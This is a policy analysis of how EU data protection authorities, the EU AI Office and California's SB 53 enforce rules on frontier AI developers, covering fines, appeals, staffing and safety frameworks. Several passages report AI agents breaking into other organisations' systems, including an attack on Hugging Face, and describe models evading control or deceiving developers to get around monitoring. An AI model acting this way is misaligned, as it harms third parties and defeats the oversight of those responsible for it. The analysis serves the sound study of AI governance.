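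The authority then asked the EDPB for an EU-wide opinion on AI training. In December 2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests could justify training in some circumstances. It also said that authorities could order a company to delete a model built on unlawfully processed data, as the FTC had made Everalbum do. Meta began training on the posts in May 2025, after a delay of nearly a year. By then it had made objecting easier, removed some identifying details from the data, and added filters to the model's output.

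X was less cooperative. In August 2024 the authority urgently asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot developed by xAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary calls this the first use of such powers by a lead authority in an AI case. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September without a fine.

In April 2025, soon after xAI acquired X, the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* notes that X had already promised to stop doing so. At the end of the year, after several rounds of questions, the Commission was still gathering information. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users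 had apparently made with Grok and published on X without the subjects' consent.

The Data Protection Commission's most recent intervention concerns AI agents, which can read a user's email and messages to act on the user's behalf. Several companies planned to train models on what their agents and similar tools found there. The commission told them that this would violate the GDPR, and they have now promised not to train on private communications, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026). It did not name the companies.

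Most of this work takes place before a product reaches the public. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and X. In March 2025, for example, LinkedIn told the authority about AI training that it intended to start in November (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, 2025). Companies take part voluntarily (Data Protection Commission, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026), but they know that the authority can open an inquiry or go to court if they ignore it.

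Meta's year-long delay probably worries other developers more than OpenAI's fine does. A delay costs a company money immediately, and the loss doesn't depend on the outcome of an appeal.

### What happens to the fines

Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in GDPR fines by the end of 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These include the largest GDPR fine up to that point, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. But the state can't collect an Irish fine until a court confirms it, and large companies usually appeal. TikTok has appealed its €530 million fine, which made up all but €773,000 of the Irish total for 2025.

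| Organisation | Fine | Authority and year | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | €746 million | Luxembourg, 2021 | A court annulled it in March 2026 and the regulator must reconsider |
| TikTok | €530 million | Ireland, 2025 | Under appeal at the end of 2025 |
| LinkedIn | €310 million | Ireland, 2024 | Under appeal at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | €15 million | Italy, 2024 | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
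| City of Dublin Education and Training Board | €125,000 | Ireland, 2025 | A court confirmed it in December 2025 |

Companies whose fines were annulled may still have broken the law. The Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR, but annulled the fine because the regulator hadn't properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The regulator may still impose another fine. But to a manager estimating the expected penalty, a fine that might be due in 2030 counts for less than one due now.

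Cases are slow even before they reach court, and a developer can replace its leading model several times while one is pending. The Dublin education board reported a data breach in November 2018 and was fined in June 2025. Another Irish inquiry, into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory, began in October 2019 and reached a draft decision in December 2025. A Meta user who asked for a copy of their data in 2018 was still waiting for a final decision seven years later, when Meta went to court to challenge a preliminary draft.

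Courts can also suspend a regulator's order to stop an activity while the company appeals. The Irish authority had told TikTok to suspend transfers of European users' data to China if it couldn't make them lawful within six months. TikTok argued that complying would cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff. In November 2025 the High Court put the order on hold until it could hear TikTok's appeal, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The Irish authority's appeal against that ruling is going to the Supreme Court. An AI developer told to withdraw a model could make a similar argument about cost.

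The TikTok case also exposed a problem with detection. During the inquiry, TikTok said it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the authority that some data had been stored there, which it said it had discovered in February. The authority had investigated on the basis of a false account and learned this from the company itself. The authority has since opened another inquiry and inspected TikTok's offices.

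The Irish authority had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget for the year of €29.12 million, about six hours of OpenAI's current revenue. It also handles complaints about schools, hospitals and shops, and it received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. Its staff is large compared with the FTC's privacy division, but too small to look closely at every model.

The law itself may also become weaker. In 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that would make it easier for AI developers to rely on legitimate interests.

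### Effects on privacy and safety staff

Privacy staff at AI companies have gained work that executives can't easily skip. The Irish authority has read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents about AI products, which staff at each company had to write. When a person complains about a company, the authority generally contacts the company's data protection officer first, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). An officer who predicts that the authority will object to a launch can also cite what happened to Meta.

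It is harder to tell whether these officers now win more arguments. The public record consists mostly of regulators' statements, court papers and lawyers' commentary, and includes nothing like Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews with American privacy officers. The plans to train on private messages suggest that a protected officer is not enough, because companies of this kind almost certainly have to appoint one and the plans still reached the regulator. The officers may have seen no problem, or they may have objected and lost. They may also have encouraged their employers to consult the authority because they expected it to take the officers' side, which would fit the theory well.

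Safety staff have gained much less. The second Grok inquiry comes closest to their work, because it concerns what a model will produce and not only the data used to train it. An employee who wants an image generator to refuse requests to undress real people can now point to an open investigation. But data protection law covers only personal data, and a model can explain how to make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network without misusing any.

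The Garante's order came 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. OpenAI reported that its safety testing included checking whether GPT-4 could help people obtain weapons. The Garante had no reason under the GDPR to ask about those tests, and OpenAI did not have to repeat or extend any of them to bring ChatGPT back to Italy.

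## The EU AI Office: powers, staff and first requests

The EU AI Act lets the AI Office ask about the weapons tests that were outside the Garante's remit. The office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, test those models, order them off the European market and fine the developers. By early December it had announced no fines under these rules.

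### Who the rules cover

The rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop models able to perform many different tasks and offer them in the EU. They apply wherever a company is headquartered, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Under Article 53, every provider must document how it trained and tested its model, including the test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

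Extra duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The Commission says a model's autonomy or ability to use software tools can decide whether it belongs in the category. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork in Article 53, but not for models with systemic risk.

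Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists the systemic risks as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of this is work that a safety team typically does, but neither Section 5 nor the GDPR requires it.

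Some of the duties begin before release. A company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from sale and use. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it is disputed whether this exempts internal testing.

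### From a request to a fine

Enforcement normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the provider must keep, or for any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

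If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, lets the Commission request source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The AI Office could therefore repeat a safety team's tests without the company watching, which makes it riskier for the developer to leave a bad result out of the documentation.

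Article 93 allows the Commission to request changes from a provider, and a company that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model if that is necessary and appropriate, and Article 93 does not require such an evaluation first.

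A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding, much like an FTC consent order. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks those commitments.

In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider broke the law. This power is the closest equivalent under the AI Act to the Garante's ban on ChatGPT. A company might challenge it in court, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures and the Commission added them in its own procedural rules.

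Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies to withholding information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for those breaches.

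Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is about $392 million. In the hypothetical case of a developer that gains $200 million by releasing a model early, a fine of that size would deter executives only if they thought the chance of paying it was above 51%. If OpenAI's 2026 revenue were $30 billion, the maximum fine in 2027 would be $900 million, and that threshold would fall to 22%.

Two other EU laws, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), set higher ceilings on fines. The DSA covers large online platforms and search engines, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The DSA deals with matters such as ChatGPT's effects on elections and minors, but not with how OpenAI builds or trains its models.

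| Law | Ceiling, as a share of worldwide turnover | Maximum for OpenAI, from 2025 revenue | Time OpenAI takes to earn this at $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 3% | $392 million | 2.9 days |
| GDPR | 4% | $523 million | 3.8 days |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | $784 million | 5.7 days |

Google's exposure is far greater because the calculation includes revenue from search and advertising. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is more than €9 billion.

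Losing the European market could cost OpenAI more than the maximum fine. Suppose a fifth of its revenue came from the EU (the share is invented). With total revenue of $50 billion a year, a complete withdrawal would cost it about $27 million a day, and the loss would exceed the $392 million fine in just over two weeks. Withdrawing a single model would cost less, since some customers would switch to an older one.

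Fines will take much longer. The Commission first has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as sending a request for information, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

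### The Code of Practice

The Act requires state-of-the-art testing without defining it, and the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and publishes a guide to the Act.)

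Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they are meeting their duties, while other companies must show the Commission that they are meeting them in another adequate way. According to Christoph, the Commission has also told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Kroet reported. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The trade publication TechInformed reported that xAI called the rest of the Code "overreach" and that no Chinese company was on the list. xAI has therefore promised as much as OpenAI on catastrophic risk, while Meta and the Chinese developers have promised nothing under the Code. The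 Act still binds all of these companies, including those that did not sign.

The safety chapter commits each signatory to writing, applying and updating a safety framework that explains how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. The company has to assess those risks before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one, and report to the AI Office on why it considers them acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond industry practice at the time and would improve safety if enough companies adopted the Code.

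Commitment 8 of the chapter requires a signatory to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the company, from the board to the teams that work on the model. It must assign some people to manage the risks and others to oversee that work and check that it is adequate, and give them all enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and the people who assess risks have enough independence. It may not retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities in good faith.

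A safety team that needs more computing power for its tests can cite this commitment in a budget meeting. But the company decides who gets each responsibility and, initially, what resources are enough. The Code also doesn't protect any position the way the GDPR protects the data protection officer, so a company could comply by giving the main role to an executive who is also responsible for sales.

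Short and Toffel's findings on factories give some reason for optimism about the Code, because the AI Office can monitor signatories closely if it has enough staff.

### What the AI Omnibus delayed

Model providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the intervening year as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, though developers have since replaced most of the leading ones.

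The year without sanctions is a useful test of what the duties achieve by themselves. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The largest companies could easily have afforded to write a summary, so they probably hesitated because disclosure might expose them to copyright claims or help competitors, and the Commission couldn't yet fine them for withholding it.

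In November 2025 the Commission moved to postpone other parts of the Act by proposing the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

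The Omnibus postponed a large part of the EU's main AI law shortly before that part was due to take effect, and the EU may do the same again. But the Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers, or the date on which enforcement of those rules began, even though the EU had an obvious opportunity to postpone them too.

The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The small office already had to supervise OpenAI's models, and must now supervise many of OpenAI's products too.

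### The size of the AI Office

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office was gaining another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried at the end of July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The 38 were probably not on top of the 36, since two months later the New York Times put the AI safety unit at only about 40 people, as Uuk recounts. The whole Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many work on other things, such as supporting research and encouraging businesses to adopt AI.

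The safety unit is about as large as the FTC's privacy division was in 2014, and much smaller than the Irish data protection authority. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement and can't compel anyone, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

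In some ways the Office has more capacity than its headcount suggests. It has few frontier developers to supervise, and if there are ten, its 36 people amount to between three and four for each. The developers have to run most of the tests themselves, so the Office can spend its time checking their work. For its own evaluations it can hire outside experts, either from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. The panel can have up to 60 members, who can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. Under the July regulation, the Commission is to look at an expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which is sensible but may rule out some of the best candidates. Christoph thinks few people outside the companies are qualified to evaluate frontier models in any case.

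The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. It has opened several channels for reporting violations. Members of the public can complain about AI systems the Office supervises, companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider, and people who work with providers can use a separate whistleblower tool. The Office promises to treat reports confidentially. The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation.

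The whistleblower tool could help the AI Office detect violations more than another ten inspectors would, because a single researcher may know that a company skipped a test or reworded its results. It is less clear how much the tool protects that researcher. Most frontier developers employ their safety staff in the United States, where EU law can do little to stop an employer from firing them, so a US employee who uses the tool is protected mainly by the employer not finding out.

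Christoph also sees an advantage in the Commission's direct control of enforcement. Under the GDPR, OpenAI escaped its Italian fine because its case had moved to Ireland. A developer can't escape a fine that way under the AI Act, because the Commission supervises every general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider opens its European office.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's law firm, which represents AI providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In the requests, the Office assumed that companies had used the year to work out whether their models carried systemic risk, write their documentation, and either sign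 the Code or find another way to meet its requirements.

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of these probably concerned copyright, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. The Commission was pursuing developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

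Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitored models after release. These questions came a few weeks after AI agents from several developers had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

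For the first time, a regulator that can fine frontier developers has asked them in detail about the work of safety teams. An employee who thinks outside testers need another two weeks with a model can now point out that the Commission has asked about exactly that. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, so the lawyers drafting the answer have a reason to ask the safety team what happened.

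The requests were also the mildest formal step available. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 91 of the AI Act does not separate simple requests from compulsory ones, and Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any request. But according to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering, which suggests that it intends to follow a similar sequence.

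Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said some had received no request because the European Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission had said before August that informal "technical compliance dialogues" would remain its first choice, and that it might use its formal powers if these were not enough. Private conversations may well persuade a company to fix a problem sooner than a formal case would, but they do little to deter other companies, which never hear about the correction.

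### Pressure from Washington and industry

The Commission, not the AI Office, decides whether to impose fines. It also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has treated EU technology rules as a trade grievance. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA that December. Later that month, the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

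Virkkunen acknowledged in autumn 2026 that Washington also opposes international regulation of AI, on the grounds that it would hold back innovation. She said the EU would keep enforcing its own rules. But according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, because doing so could damage Europe's economy and foreign relations if other countries didn't follow.

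Industry has mostly argued that the rules will leave Europe behind. Meta made that case publicly when it refused to sign the Code, and similar fears about competitiveness helped to delay the high-risk rules. The argument has some merit, since an American developer that finds the rules too expensive can release a model in Europe months late, as Meta did with its assistant. But a developer that releases late also loses sales, and the Act does not exempt European developers such as Mistral.

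*Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) argues that the Commission can't police American companies properly while it is courting their government. The GDPR already requires data protection authorities to be independent, and the article calls for an independent enforcer for the EU's digital laws as well. But independence alone doesn't guarantee enforcement, since the article also criticises Ireland's Data Protection Commission, one of those independent authorities, for closing 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision.

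There is also pressure for stronger enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said after the summer's break-ins that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Zenner works for Voss, so their criticisms are not independent. By autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic also faced inquiries.

The best evidence of how the Commission will behave is its enforcement of the DSA. The DSA's rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph argues that platforms began to take compliance more seriously once they saw these proceedings, although the Commission fined nobody in the first year. The Commission has also generally been willing to confront American companies. The Associated Press reports that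 it imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies under other laws in the week before the AI Act powers took effect.

The DSA comparison suggests that enforcement could be slow. X's fine came two years after the Commission opened proceedings, and Christoph notes that the DSA team was larger than the AI Office and had experience from competition cases. If the AI Office opened its first proceedings at the end of 2026 and kept to the same pace, the first fine would come at the end of 2028. The delay wouldn't reduce the maximum fine, but for those two years executives would have no example of a fined developer to worry about.

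Binding commitments could come much sooner. To end an inquiry, a developer might promise the Commission that outside experts would test every new model before release. Its safety staff could then cite that binding commitment, as Twitter's security employees could cite the company's FTC order.

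## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

In California, a frontier developer's safety promises can become binding without an agreement with a regulator. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

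### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 followed the failure of a much stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required developers to hire outside auditors, and created a state board to set auditing standards.

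The maximum penalty would have risen with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. According to *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for legislators, a developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of that cost if its model injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If the computing power cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the maximum would have been $100 million for the first offence and $300 million for later ones.

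Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He also wanted rules based on more evidence and convened a group of researchers, who reported in June 2025. The following month Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out the group's advice on transparency, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced.

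*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53. Earlier versions required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, protected contractors who reported dangers, and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. They also required companies to report more kinds of incidents that had not hurt anyone. Legislators had removed these provisions by September 2025, and Newsom signed the bill at the end of that month. Anthropic had supported it, while industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

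### What developers have to do

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training such a model and whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 26 times that threshold.

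As training gets more efficient, a company could build a model as dangerous as those SB 53 covers while staying below the law's computing threshold. Unlike the European Commission, California's officials can't designate a model below the threshold for regulation. Only the legislature can change the law's definition of a frontier model, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

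SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

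A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose such a risk, what safeguards it will apply, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. SB 53 therefore clearly covers internal use, which the EU AI Act may not cover.

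When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report can be part of the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

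Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
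- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most categories of reportable incident require someone to have been hurt. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack did not count as a reportable loss of control unless it caused death or injury. Only the deception category lets the state learn about a dangerous model before it does harm, and that category depends on the developer's judgment of how much the risk has increased.

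### The size of the penalty

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no civil penalty under the act for neglecting them.

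At its current annualized revenue, OpenAI takes ten and a half minutes to bring in enough to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. At its 2025 revenue, it would have taken 40 minutes. The developer in the invented example stands to gain $200 million from an early release, so waiting would be cheaper only if it expected to pay the maximum penalty for each of more than 200 separate violations.

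The act doesn't specify how to count violations. A court might treat a missing risk assessment as one violation, or as several if the developer promised several assessments in its framework. Even with a high count, the total fines would probably be far below the European maximum of $392 million for OpenAI.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a rival company or a member of the public who spots a broken promise has to persuade the attorney general to act. SB 53 also gives no state agency the power to test a model, inspect a developer's offices or halt a release. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under other laws, but no state official has powers like those of the EU AI Office.

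### From a promise to a legal duty

SB 53 could still help safety staff, because it legally requires their employer to follow its own written safety framework. Suppose the framework says that before each release, outside experts will test whether the new model can help someone make biological weapons. If executives want to skip the test to save two weeks, a safety researcher can point out that this would break state law.

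California's attorney general only has to show that a company didn't follow its framework, whereas the FTC has to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers. Safety staff often help write these frameworks, so they can influence which promises become binding.

That gives the company a reason to promise less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the act sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A framework that promises "appropriate testing by qualified experts" is much harder to break than one that names the test, the deadline and the result that would stop a release, so lawyers who read drafts with the penalty in mind will tend to prefer the vaguer wording.

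Several things discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists and competitors can see what it has removed. It may still be able to drop a promise, release the model and explain itself afterwards. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised the European Commission a detailed framework, and a vague document written for California would look odd beside it. Even the low penalty helps, because a company has little to gain by rewriting a whole framework to avoid the risk of a $1 million penalty.

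*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write testing methods into a statute. But a state agency could set minimum standards and update them every year, and SB 53 gives no agency that job.

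### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

The act protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", a description that fits much of a safety team. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

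Large developers must also run a channel for these employees to report anonymously. The company has to update the employee every month on its response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the employee accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share the report with that director. A researcher whose manager has suppressed a warning can therefore still get it to the board, and the manager can't legally prevent this. That may matter more than the $1 million penalty.

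The protection is narrow, though. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, although developers may use them for some of their testing. The act also leaves out employees outside safety roles, such as an engineer on a product team who notices that a model has been getting around its monitoring. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law, especially if it promises little in its framework. The act also doesn't protect safety staff who go to journalists.

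Safety staff can also report dangers from models too small to count as frontier models, because the whistleblower rules cover general-purpose models of any size at a frontier developer. So an employee can warn the attorney general about a danger that the company has no duty to report.

### The first year

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each kind of risk, it would assign the model to one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards. Harmful manipulation isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but is on the EU's list of systemic risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both SB 53 and EU rules in mind.

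OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tiers for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said that policy remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks.

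The older policy produced some of the same information. Under it, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that worried people most that summer. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have violated its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may instead have violated the duty to publish a summary of its assessments. OpenAI could argue that its other evaluations were equivalent, and no court has decided the question.

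If a court counted each missing tier as a separate violation, missing tiers for four risks in each of three releases would make twelve violations. The maximum penalty would be $12 million, or about two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

Publishing the tiers would have taken OpenAI almost no effort if it had already done the assessments. A company that took the threat seriously would probably have had someone check each system card against the framework before release. Either nobody did this, or someone did and the lawyers concluded that the older policy was enough. Neither suggests that SB 53 gave the safety team much influence over the release, although the public record doesn't show what happened inside the company.

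The case is more encouraging about detection, because a small nonprofit found the alleged violations by comparing public documents, without inspectors or subpoenas. But outsiders can check only promises that leave a public trace. They could not have checked this way whether OpenAI followed its rules for a model it used only internally. Other developers may also draw the wrong lesson and make vaguer promises, since OpenAI got into trouble by promising something specific. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

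By early December 2026, no lawsuit seeking a penalty under SB 53 had become public. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The public can't easily tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the act exempts those reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but it also keeps executives at one developer from learning that the state has been questioning another.

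Little public information is available about the state's staff for this work. The Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice. The attorney general has more capacity than the act's record suggests, since the complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta.

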